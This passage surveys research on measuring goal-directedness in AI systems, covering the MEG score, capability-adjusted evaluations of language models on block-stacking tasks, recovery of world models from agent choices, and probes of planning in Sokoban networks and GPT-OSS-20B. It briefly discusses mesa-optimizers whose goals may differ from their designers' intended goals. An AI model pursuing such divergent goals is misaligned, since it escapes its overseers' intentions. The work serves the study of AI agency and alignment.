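The test uses a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices respond to the cell in front of the triangle and to its last move, which gives 24 situations and more than 10¹⁴ possible rules. Each agent has one of the balloons as its goal.

| What the triangle does | Better explanation | Odds in its favour |
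|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 100 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route produces longer odds than the direct one because that balloon is hard to reach and few simple rules would lead to it. This partly answers adamShimi's worry that incompetent agents look like non-agents. But the result depends on which goals the observer considers. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the agent explanation scored better only if the observer allowed goals to change.

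Suppose the system in the key example matches ten doors in a row, five of each colour. If it is a device, it has one fixed chance of matching at red doors and another at blue doors. If it is an agent that wants the reward, it has a single chance of slipping at any door. When every value of each chance is equally likely beforehand, the ten matches have a probability of 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36 for a device and 1/11 for an agent. If device and agent are also equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is 36/47, or 0.77. A hundred matches would raise it to 0.96.

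However, an observer who has thought of the rule "match the colours" can describe a device that also has a single chance of slipping. If that is the only device under consideration, both explanations give every record the same probability, and the answer stays at 0.5 however many doors the system matches. The system is then a borderline case, like the thermostat. Orseau and colleagues accept this consequence and describe their probability as subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge.

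### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree instead of classifying a system as either an agent or a device. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), scores how much better than chance a hypothesised goal predicts a system's actions.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves towards it 80% of the time. The hypothesised goal gives a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A perfectly rational mouse with this goal would never go the wrong way, so predicting this mouse's behaviour from the goal also requires a model of how an imperfect agent would pursue it.

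The calculation has three steps:

1. For every average utility that some policy can achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies are the candidate predictors.
2. Choose the predictor that gives the highest average log probability to the mouse's actual moves.
3. Subtract the average log probability that purely random choice gives to the same moves.

Taking the most random policy at each level avoids any assumption about the mouse beyond how well it does. In symbols, if π is the system's policy, π′ a candidate predictor and n the number of available actions, then

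MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[Σ (log π′(a | s) − log(1/n))],

where the sum runs over the system's decisions and the expectation is over what happens when it follows π. The logarithms are natural, so the score is in nats.

For a single decision, each predictor chooses action a in situation s with a probability proportional to exp(β × E[utility | a, s]), where β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the predictor chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more reliably. A negative β makes worse actions more likely than better ones.

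The best predictor for this mouse has β = ln 2, which gives a 0.8 probability of moving towards the cheese. Its average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random choice, and the difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always finds the cheese has a MEG of 0.69.

These figures don't depend on the units of utility, because doubling all the utilities just halves the best β. If β were fixed, doubling the utilities would improve the perfect mouse's average log probability from −0.13 to −0.018.

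MEG is 0 for a system that acts at random and can't exceed the sum of log n over all its decisions. A system reaches this maximum if it follows either the only optimal policy for the goal or the only worst one, so an agent that always takes the wrong key scores as highly for the reward as one that always takes the right key. MacDermott and colleagues note that the observer can make the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

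### Calculating the score over many steps

When a system makes a series of decisions, an observer can find the predictors by soft value iteration, which works backwards from the end like the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[r + (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s′, a′))].

Here r is the utility received at this step, s′ is the next state, and the sum runs over the actions a′ available there. At the last step, Q is the expected utility. Every next action contributes to the sum, and better actions contribute more, whereas the Bellman equation uses only the best next action. As β grows, the softened maximum approaches the ordinary maximum. The predictor then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)).

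To find the best β, the observer starts with a guess, calculates the resulting predictor, and compares its average utility with the system's. The observer raises β if the system does better and lowers β if the system does worse. When the two averages agree, the observer has found the best predictor. The search can't get stuck at a merely local peak, because predictive accuracy is a concave function of β. For a perfect system, β rises without limit, but the score still converges.

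If the goal is unknown, the observer can choose a target and search for the utility function over that target that best predicts the system's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues use a neural network to assign a utility to each state, and adjust its weights together with β. The search can stop at a local optimum, so the result is only a lower bound on the true score.

They tried both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but most of the top row is a cliff. With probability 0.3, wind blows the agent one square further up than its move would take it. The goal is worth 10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. One experiment varied the number of goal squares and scored an optimal policy in each case.

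| Number of goal squares | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

More policies do well when the goal region is larger, so success becomes weaker evidence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues say the score for the true reward falls as the task gets easier, although it rises slightly from three goal squares to four. The scores in the right-hand column stay high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy better than the true reward does. With one goal square, the search found a utility function that scored below the true reward, so the search can miss a good explanation.

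The other experiment made the policy increasingly random. With random moves 10% of the time, it scored 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best utility found. At 50% the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and at 90% both were close to 0. The large gap at 10% probably arises because the predictors make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while this policy moves at random just as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. To match the policy's low average utility, the predictor for the true reward has to be very random everywhere. An observer who relied on the true-reward score would badly underestimate how purposeful the policy is.

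### The score does not fall with distance

In the key example, the agent that matches every door has a MEG of ln 2, or 0.693, for the reward. Keys lost on the way don't change this value, because they only shrink the gap in expected reward between the right key and the wrong one, and a larger β compensates. But the bits of optimisation that reach the reward fall with every room.

| Rooms before the door | Chance of reward | Bits of optimisation at the reward | MEG for the reward |
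|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.396 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.126 | 0.693 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.693 |

The two measures differ because MEG depends on how well the goal predicts the choice, not on how much of the choice's influence reaches the outcome. MEG equals the divergence between the system's choices and random ones, minus the part the goal fails to predict. The matching agent's choices diverge from random ones by 1 bit, or 0.693 nats, and the goal predicts all of that divergence.

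Distance can still lower the score if the agent responds weakly to small differences in expected reward. An agent that matches 80% of doors after three rooms has a β of 1.90. If it kept the same β in a corridor of fifty rooms, it would match only 50.2% of doors, and its MEG would be about 0.00001.

The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) measures influence and direction separately. Its "agency" is the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities of the outcome that any policy could produce. Its "intention quotient" places the actual policy on a scale from avoiding the outcome (0) to achieving it (1). In the example with the keys, agency falls from 0.729 with three rooms to 0.005 with fifty, while the matching agent's intention quotient stays at 1. Unlike MEG without a sign, the quotient distinguishes the matching agent from one that always takes the wrong key.

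### Which target to choose

The score depends heavily on the target. If an observer allows any utility function over the target variables, three agents from the key example score as follows:

| Agent | Key held at the door | Key and the door's colour | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the door | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Always takes red | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Picks at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The matching agent scores 0 when the target is the key alone. A goal of holding a particular key would favour that key whatever the door's colour, but this agent takes each key half of the time, so no such goal predicts its choices better than chance. When the target also includes the door's colour, the goal of holding the matching key predicts every choice.

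The first two agents would both get the maximum score if the target were their own actions at each door. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy has the maximum MEG for its own actions if the utility functions are flexible enough, because an observer can always invent a goal that matches those actions, such as taking the red key at red doors and the blue key at blue doors, or the reverse. For the same reason, they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative. The target has to be something in the environment, which also prevents a rock from counting as goal-directed on the grounds that it wants to do whatever it does.

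### Looking for a distant goal nearby

The target doesn't have to be as far away as the outcome that worries the observer. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a layer S screens off a target T from the system's decisions, then

MEG for T ≤ MEG for S.

The condition is that, once we know S, the decisions give no further information about T. This is also the check for a layer in the causal graph.

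The proof turns any goal about the target into a goal about the layer by rating each of the layer's states at the average utility it leads to. For example, if the goal is the reward, holding a matching key after the second room is worth 0.9 and anything else is worth 0. A state's rating doesn't depend on the policy that led to it, so every policy has the same expected utility under both goals. Each predictor for the reward is therefore also a predictor for the layer, and the maximum over the layer's predictors can't be lower than the maximum over the reward's.

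This can save an observer a lot of work. With fifty rooms, even an agent that always takes the right key gets the reward only once in about 194 episodes, so estimating how each choice affects the reward takes many runs. The observer can instead test for goals about the key and the door's colour after the first room, when the agent still has the key 90% of the time. If no goal about those two variables predicts the agent's choices, no goal about the reward does either. The observer needs to consider both variables together, because the matching agent scores 0 for the key alone. If a neural network searches for the best utility function, a low score may only mean that the search failed.

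The converse of the theorem is false. The agent that always takes the red key scores 0.693 for the layer containing the key and the door's colour, but 0 for the reward. Its goal is about the colour of its key, which doesn't determine the reward on its own.

The three grips from the discussion of planning are another counterexample, because no goal about the reward favours the ordinary grip over both of the others. An agent that always uses the ordinary grip has a MEG of ln 3, or 1.10, for the grip, but only 0.022 for the reward. An agent that always uses the firm grip scores 1.10 for both. A high score for a nearby layer therefore doesn't show whether the system has a goal about any later layer, though a low score is evidence against all such goals.

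### What the score leaves out

MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in one environment, and the result may not carry over to another. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first steps lead them to different parts of the environment.

The swapped locks also show why the direction of a goal matters. A fixed policy that keeps matching colours after the swap never gets the reward, so it is now the worst possible policy, but its MEG for the reward is still 0.693. The observer can detect this by using the signed version of MEG, or by mixing normal and swapped locks in equal numbers and letting the agent see which is in use. In the mixed test, the fixed policy is right half the time and scores 0, while an agent that takes whichever key works scores 0.693. MacDermott and colleagues suggest extending MEG to such interventions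 in future work.

The observer can calculate MEG without a complete causal graph, but must run different policies in the environment, so a record of past behaviour isn't enough. The method may also be too slow for large environments, and the published experiments cover only small ones.

### Separating willingness from ability

MEG has a low value for an agent that wants the reward but sees colours badly. If it matches 55% of doors, its score is 0.005, the same as for an agent that could match every door but rarely bothers. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these cases. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has for a given goal, and measure it by

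GD = (actual return − random return) / (best return with its capabilities − random return),

using average returns throughout. A GD of 1 means full use of the system's abilities, and 0 means no better than random.

Suppose a separate eye test shows that the agent can identify 55% of colours. Its best chance of reward is then 0.55 × 0.729 = 0.401. It achieves this, so its GD is 1. If the test instead shows 80%, its best chance is 0.583 and its GD is (0.401 − 0.3645) / (0.583 − 0.3645), or about 0.17.

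Everitt and colleagues tested language models in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, the typical error is 0.8 cm after one reading and 0.2 cm after averaging sixteen.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
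|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the highest possible tower from two blocks | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as high as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite disruptions | The same, plus building |
| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights | All of the above |

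In the tasks with disruptions, each action had a 20% chance of changing to a random one, and the reply had a 20% chance of containing an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

To predict how well a model could do at information gathering, the researchers recorded its errors when its only task was to estimate one block's height. A simulation then added errors of that size to the true heights, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest, and recorded the height of the tower they made. The average over 10,000 simulations was the return expected from a model that measured just as carefully during the larger task.

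They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs per task for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more readings, but it took no more and built a poor tower.

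Models that were good at building didn't always make full use of that skill in a larger task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building when that was the whole task, but they did no better than the other models when they had to both plan and build. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes on the combined task but still had very high GD, because they built about as well within it as they did separately.

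Performance fell sharply for measuring, which comes at the start of a task, but much less for building, which comes at the end. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the models may be less impatient near the end, a possible sign that effort declines when its payoff is further away. But measuring and building are different skills, so testing this would require placing the same subtask at different points in a task.

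Language models can also do worse work in long conversations, which could have explained the results. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they organised the same work themselves, so length wasn't the full explanation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but the encouraged model still fell far short of its predicted best.

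The method assumes that a model tries harder on short subtasks than on long tasks, and that it understands how the subtasks fit together. The logs support the second assumption, although some tasks had to include a hint that the first arrangement might not be the best. A model with a low score may still have goals. For example, its developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, and it may put that goal ahead of building the tower. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that GD measures a fairly stable trait. But all the tasks involved blocks, all the models are now old, and the tests left out models that reason at length before answering, because they often invented the environment's replies.

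In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on grids it could see in full. The share of optimal moves fell steadily as the distance to the goal rose to 20 steps. Much of this decline came from grid size and the number of walls. With those held constant, distance reduced the share only in the larger grids. Longer routes are also harder to work out, so the decline doesn't show that the model gave less weight to distant goals.

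In a version with a locked door, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every trial. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, making the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal 71% of the time, against 76% in the same grid without a key, though a difference this small could be chance. A goal of reaching the exit therefore predicts most of this model's behaviour, but not its tendency to move towards useless keys.

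### Can such a score be objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively and that these scores show only how well a formal model fits a system. They support this with problem cases, most of them variations on the mouse example.

In the first case, the grid contains no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good, so Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition counts any agent as directed towards anything it cannot influence. MEG instead gives every policy a score of 0, because random choice is the only predictor when all policies have the same expected utility. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the 0 in a footnote but object that it is also the highest score available in that grid. It is, but a score of 0 still means that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal. MEG cannot detect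 that a mouse is searching for cheese when there is none, and an observer would have to add cheese to the grid to find out.

They also imagine a stone that craves cheese but can't move. Because the stone has only one possible action, its MEG can't exceed log 1, which is 0. They accept that the theory may already handle this case.

Rajcic and Søgaard next replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If the target is whether the mouse ends up in the hole, every policy again scores 0. If the target includes the side from which the mouse enters, a mouse that always goes left scores 0.693. They conclude that the answer depends on the observer's ontology. It does, but wanting to be in the hole and wanting to enter it from the left are different goals, and each has a definite score.

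They suggest that the capability-adjusted measure, GD, could deal with cases like the stone and the black hole, but MEG handles these better. In both cases, the best possible return equals the random return, so GD is 0 divided by 0.

Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or just something yellow. If these always occur together, the corresponding goals predict the same behaviour and get the same score. An observer can separate two of them by changing the environment, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin, but there will always be finer distinctions left to test. MEG can therefore support a claim that some goal of a certain kind predicts the behaviour, but it can't identify one goal as the only correct description.

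In Rajcic and Søgaard's last behavioural case, two mice move at the same moment and each bases its move on the other's. This puts a loop in the causal graph, and MEG requires a graph without loops. But two simultaneous choices can't each depend on the outcome of the other. If the mice respond to each other's earlier moves, the observer can remove the loop by drawing each time step separately. To score one mouse, the observer can also treat the other's actual policy as part of the environment. That score doesn't show how the two would adapt to each other in new circumstances, and Rajcic and Søgaard are right that calculating such strategies quickly becomes infeasible.

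The general claim seems partly correct, because an observer has to choose the variables, the environment and the class of goals, and different choices produce different scores. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* makes the related point that there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent. But the claim also seems too strong, because two observers who make the same choices will calculate the same MEG, and the system can still fail the test. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are open to using the scores as practical tools if researchers make the assumptions clear. They would rather study agents in realistic simulations with many participants, but researchers would still have to decide what to record and what counts as pursuing a goal.

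They are equally sceptical about finding goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, which they attribute to the many different sets of weights that can implement the same goal. However, the networks had learned tasks that they could solve perfectly, so an observer could probably have told them apart by testing them on examples from both. The result is a reason to doubt how much can be learned from raw weights, but the experiment didn't examine the networks' internal activity while they were working.

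## Looking inside for a world model and a plan

Finding both a world model and a plan inside a system, and showing that they determine its behaviour, would be stronger evidence that it acts for a distant outcome than any number of tests with matched doors. An observer can start looking for the world model from outside, because a capable enough agent's choices reveal how its environment works.

### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

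The idea that a good controller must contain a model of what it controls goes back at least to 1970, when Conant and Ashby published their "good regulator" theorem. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that this theorem treats any deterministic policy as a model, even one that ignores its surroundings, so an agent that always takes the red key would count as having a model of the doors.

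Richens and colleagues use "world model" in a stricter sense, to mean estimates of the transition probabilities with a limit on their error. They prove that an observer can calculate such estimates from the choices of an agent that can pursue many different goals. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
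- The agent sees the whole state, accepts a goal as an instruction, and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.
- For every goal up to some depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The number δ is the agent's failure rate.

A goal's depth is the number of subgoals the agent has to achieve in sequence. "Eventually pick up a red key, then be in the first room one step later" has a depth of 2. A goal can also offer a choice of sequences. In one example, a maintenance robot succeeds if it either repairs a machine or finds an engineer and reports the fault.

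The original key example breaks the first assumption, because the agent can't return for a second key. Suppose instead that it can go back to the rack after every crossing. An observer wants to know the probability that a red key survives the first room, which is 0.9, and gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- start by taking a red key, then make ten crossings with red keys in which at most k keys survive;
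- start by taking a blue key, then make ten crossings with red keys in which more than k keys survive.

The agent can't influence how many keys survive, so its first action is in effect a bet on that number. The observer repeats the question with increasing values of k and notes the value at which the agent changes its answer.

| k | Chance that at most k keys survive | Chance that more than k survive | Better first key |
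|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.070 | 0.930 | Blue |
| 8 | 0.264 | 0.736 | Blue |
| 9 | 0.651 | 0.349 | Red |

An optimal agent changes from blue to red at k = 9, so the observer estimates the probability as 9/10. With ten crossings, the estimates come in steps of 0.1, so it is partly luck that this one is exact.

An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 has to change at the same point. At k = 9 the best possible chance is 0.651, so the agent needs at least 0.586, but a blue key gives it only 0.349. With a failure rate of 0.5 it would need only 0.326, so it could stay with blue at k = 9, and the observer might estimate the probability as 1.

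### How accurate is the recovered model?

If p is the true transition probability and p̂ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For p = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.45 at a depth of 2 and about 0.045 at a depth of 101. The first figure doesn't apply to any actual question, because even a question about a single crossing has a depth of 3, where the bound is 0.32. Each crossing adds two subgoals and the first action adds one more, so a depth of 101 corresponds to fifty crossings. An observer who doesn't know p can use the worst case, p = 0.5, which gives a bound of 0.075 at that depth.

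Even an agent that often fails can reveal the probability accurately if its failure rate holds to a great enough depth. With a failure rate of 0.9, an agent may achieve as little as a tenth of the best possible chance of success, yet it reveals the probability to within 0.045 if that rate holds up to a depth of 901. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If the floor of the first room gives way once in a thousand crossings, the bound at a depth of 101 is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent could meet the theorem's standard without knowing about the weak floor.

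To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents gathered between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience by acting at random, learned a model from it, and planned with that model. The recovery procedure, a simplified version of the one in the proof, used only the agents' choices. The table shows its mean error over ten agents for each amount of experience.

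| Greatest goal depth | Mean error, 500 steps of experience | Mean error, 10,000 steps of experience |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Deeper questions hardly helped with the least experienced agents, probably because those agents had inaccurate models and the procedure can't find information that an agent lacks. Agents at every level of experience failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The estimates were still fairly accurate because the agents did well on average.

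These agents were built with explicit models, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from behaviour. It is weaker evidence that agents trained without an explicit model acquire one anyway. Richens and colleagues rely on the proof for that claim.

### Why a myopic agent reveals nothing

In a companion theorem, Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is perfect at goals it must reach immediately after its first action. They prove that its choices place no limit on any transition probability. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever those effects are, so any record of the agent's choices is consistent with any probability from 0 to 1.

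For example, if the goal is to have the key after the next room, a myopic agent will choose a firm grip over a loose one. The observer learns that the firm grip is at least as good, but not the survival rates, which could be 0.95 and 0.8, or 0.2 and 0.1. In the bet on ten crossings, the agent has to compare an event with its opposite, so its choice depends on the size of the probability. The agent also has to place the bet before the crossings begin, so the question needs more than one step.

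An agent can get every immediate result right without containing any recoverable estimate of how likely its actions are to work, but it needs such estimates to succeed at a wide range of longer goals. Their presence is therefore a possible sign that a system is acting for distant outcomes. If the estimates an observer recovers by querying a system about many transitions match the real probabilities, the system is very unlikely to be choosing only for immediate results.

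However, the argument doesn't work in reverse. The matching agent from the original key example would take the same keys whether each room lost 10% or 60% of them, so its choices don't reveal the loss rate. The agent serves a distant outcome, but it has only one goal, and the theorem is about agents that can serve many.

Depth also differs from distance in time. "Eventually open the door" has a depth of 1 even if the door is a thousand rooms away. Neither theorem helps with such a goal, because the first gives no useful bound at a depth of 1 and the second covers only goals that the agent must reach immediately.

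### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that can't see the whole state.

The extension to random choices requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two alternatives, and then pursues its choice as well as possible, always gets at least half of the best possible chance, yet its choices reveal nothing. With a lower failure rate, the agent has to favour the better alternative whenever the difference is large, so the observer can look for the point at which its preference changes. If m is the number of attempts, the error is at most

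√[2p(1 − p)L / m] + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln[2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ)].

For p = 0.9, δ = 0.1 and fifty crossings, this gives 0.085, nearly twice the bound for an agent that doesn't randomise.

The extension to hidden states is more surprising because it covers an agent that sees nothing. A blindfolded agent can still place its bet and then wander at random until it has made the required crossings. It may never know that it has achieved the goal, but it can't bet well without information about how often keys survive. Cifuentes notes that the result depends on goals that refer to the hidden states. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a blindfolded agent could be optimal and know nothing about the rooms. A penalty for taking too long might also break the proof, because random wandering is slow.

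Cifuentes also simplifies the questions by using only two sequences of successes and failures, rather than the 1,024 possible in a bet on ten crossings. The observer asks an optimal agent to bet on either one lost key or r surviving keys in a row. If the survival rate is 0.9, the chance of losing the next key is 0.1, while the chance of 21 survivals in a row is 0.109 and the chance of 22 is 0.098. The agent therefore bets on the survivals at r = 21 and on the loss at r = 22. From these two choices, the observer can infer that the survival rate is between 0.897 and 0.901.

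These questions come close to asking for the probability itself. Cifuentes remarks that the agent in the blindfolded case only needs to understand how to calculate which alternative is likelier. An agent that could travel anywhere but was very bad at such bets wouldn't meet the theorem's standard. Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent can't be trained without learning a world model. This seems right only if a general agent has to be good at tasks of this kind. They expect other sets of simple tasks would also be enough.

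### A recoverable model may not be in use

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. For example, an agent could look up its actions in an enormous table that lists the right one for every goal and history. An observer could recover the survival rate from this table as easily as from a planner. Whoever filled in the table needed a model, but the agent looks up each action without predicting anything.

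Conversely, a system with an accurate model may plan so badly that its choices reveal little of what it has learned. An observer with access to its internal activity might still find the model there.

If an agent does nearly as well as possible by its own model, the same questions recover the probabilities in that model, even if they are wrong. For the planner that thought each room lost 5% of keys, the questions would recover a survival rate of 0.95. They could also help with an agent that thinks blue keys open red doors, because its bets would show that it expects the blue key to work.

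Giving an agent new goals tests less of its knowledge than changing its environment. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with earlier work by two of them, which showed that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have a causal model. Suppose a lamp and a buzzer at the door always come on together. The transition probabilities are the same whether the lamp triggers the buzzer or the buzzer triggers the lamp, and an agent can pursue any goal about the two without knowing which is the cause. The agent does need to know this to predict what happens after someone disconnects the lamp.

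To find out whether a system uses what it knows, an observer has to examine how it chooses. The clearest results so far come from small networks that play a puzzle game.

### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and this may not become obvious until many moves later. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error over 250 million steps. Its designers gave it no world model or search procedure. It has a memory laid out like the 8-by-8 board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers, and it updates that memory three times before every move.

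Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and then lets the evaluated sequences influence how it acts. They looked for evidence of each of these steps in turn.

They first trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it, if it ever did, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Working out either from the current board requires predicting the agent's later moves. Probes given the network's activity did far better than similar probes given only the board. Adding the activity for the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores its plan for a square in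 the activity at that square.

Bush and colleagues then drew the predictions on the board as arrows. The arrows tended to form connected paths from boxes to targets, though some plans had gaps. The researchers could also watch the paths change while the network was computing. In one example, the network started with a short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The network built several paths at a time, working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

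To check that the network uses the readable arrows and doesn't just produce them as a by-product, Bush and colleagues changed the representations of the plan inside the network. The agent then formed and carried out the plans they had chosen for it. They also found that the plans emerged at about the point in training when the network began to benefit from extra computing time.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network represents its future moves as activity in particular sections of its memory, which they call path channels. The connections between these channels encode how each move changes a position, so they form part of a learned transition model. These connections extend paths one square at a time from the boxes and from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative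 values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, and another path can then replace it.

Conference slides from the same team, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, describe two changes that damaged the mechanism as expected. When the researchers removed the negative values, the agent ignored a wall in its path. When they removed the connections through which competing directions suppress each other, the network could no longer choose between plans. The slides show only individual examples, so we can't tell from them how reliable these effects are.

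The network's behaviour fits this account. Early in a level it often walks in circles before touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points for each step. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that it has learned to do this to gain time for more computation. When they showed it the starting position several times before letting it move, it solved more levels.

These results make it harder to distinguish a planner from a policy that learned from reward, and an observer can't tell which of the two a system is from its training method alone. But this network's transition model is in its fixed connections, so the network would probably fail a test like the swapped locks. If the rules changed so that boxes moved the opposite way, it would keep planning with the old rules.

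Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, a system that searches for ways to reach a goal and is itself the product of an optimisation process. Such a system's goal can differ from the one its designers trained it for. In Sokoban the two goals are hard to separate, because putting boxes on targets is what earns the reward. Finding a plan inside the network does not by itself show which goal the plan serves.

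### Maps and plans in a language model

Researchers have also looked for internal models and plans in language models, and Arghal and colleagues review several of these studies. In one, a model trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello developed a representation of the board that affected its predictions. In others, language models selected later words before writing the words in between, as a poet might choose a rhyme before writing the rest of the line. The planned outcome in these cases is a short distance ahead and part of the model's own text, whereas an agent that acts in an environment also has to predict what its actions will do there.

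Arghal and colleagues looked for such predictions in GPT-OSS-20B, the open-weight OpenAI model from their grid tests. The model received each grid as text and chose one move at a time. In earlier trials with hidden squares, it kept retracing its steps and walking towards known dead ends, as did GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model.

The model's behaviour mostly looked goal-directed. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to its performance. When it needed to fetch a key, 98.7% of its moves were optimal, but it was also drawn to useless keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions didn't fully override this association.

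To find out what the model represented, they recorded its internal activity just before it began to reason about a move and again just after it finished, then trained probes to identify what was on each square from that activity. Using the activity from before reasoning, a small neural network probe got about 70% of squares right, and nearly 76% on 11-by-11 grids. A linear probe got only 39% right on the same grids, so the information isn't in a simple form. The recovered maps usually marked the agent and the goal in roughly the right place but spread each over several squares, and they showed walls poorly.

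A blurred map could explain some of the model's mistakes, because a bad move on the real grid might be a good one on the map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the recovered map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from a faulty picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

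This evidence is suggestive but inconclusive. Averaged over grid sizes, about 87% of the model's moves fitted the real grid, while 82.5% fitted the recovered map. Some moves that were wrong on the real grid would also be right on an inaccurate map by chance, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one is optimal. When Arghal and colleagues allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, more moves fitted the maps than the real grid, but each extra candidate can only increase the number of moves that count as correct.

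They also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activity at a single moment. The decoder had to produce all ten at once, so it couldn't use its first predictions to work out the later ones. The best decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time from activity after the model had reasoned, and 41.5% of the time from activity before. But for sequences of five or more moves, predictions from the activity before reasoning were more accurate.

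| Moves in a row | Correct, from activity before reasoning | Correct by random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 5.0% | 0.02% |
| 7 | 3.8% | 0.006% |

Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that the model starts with a coarse long-range plan and that reasoning narrows its focus to the next move. The map's accuracy fell from about 75% to 60% over the same period, which fits that account.

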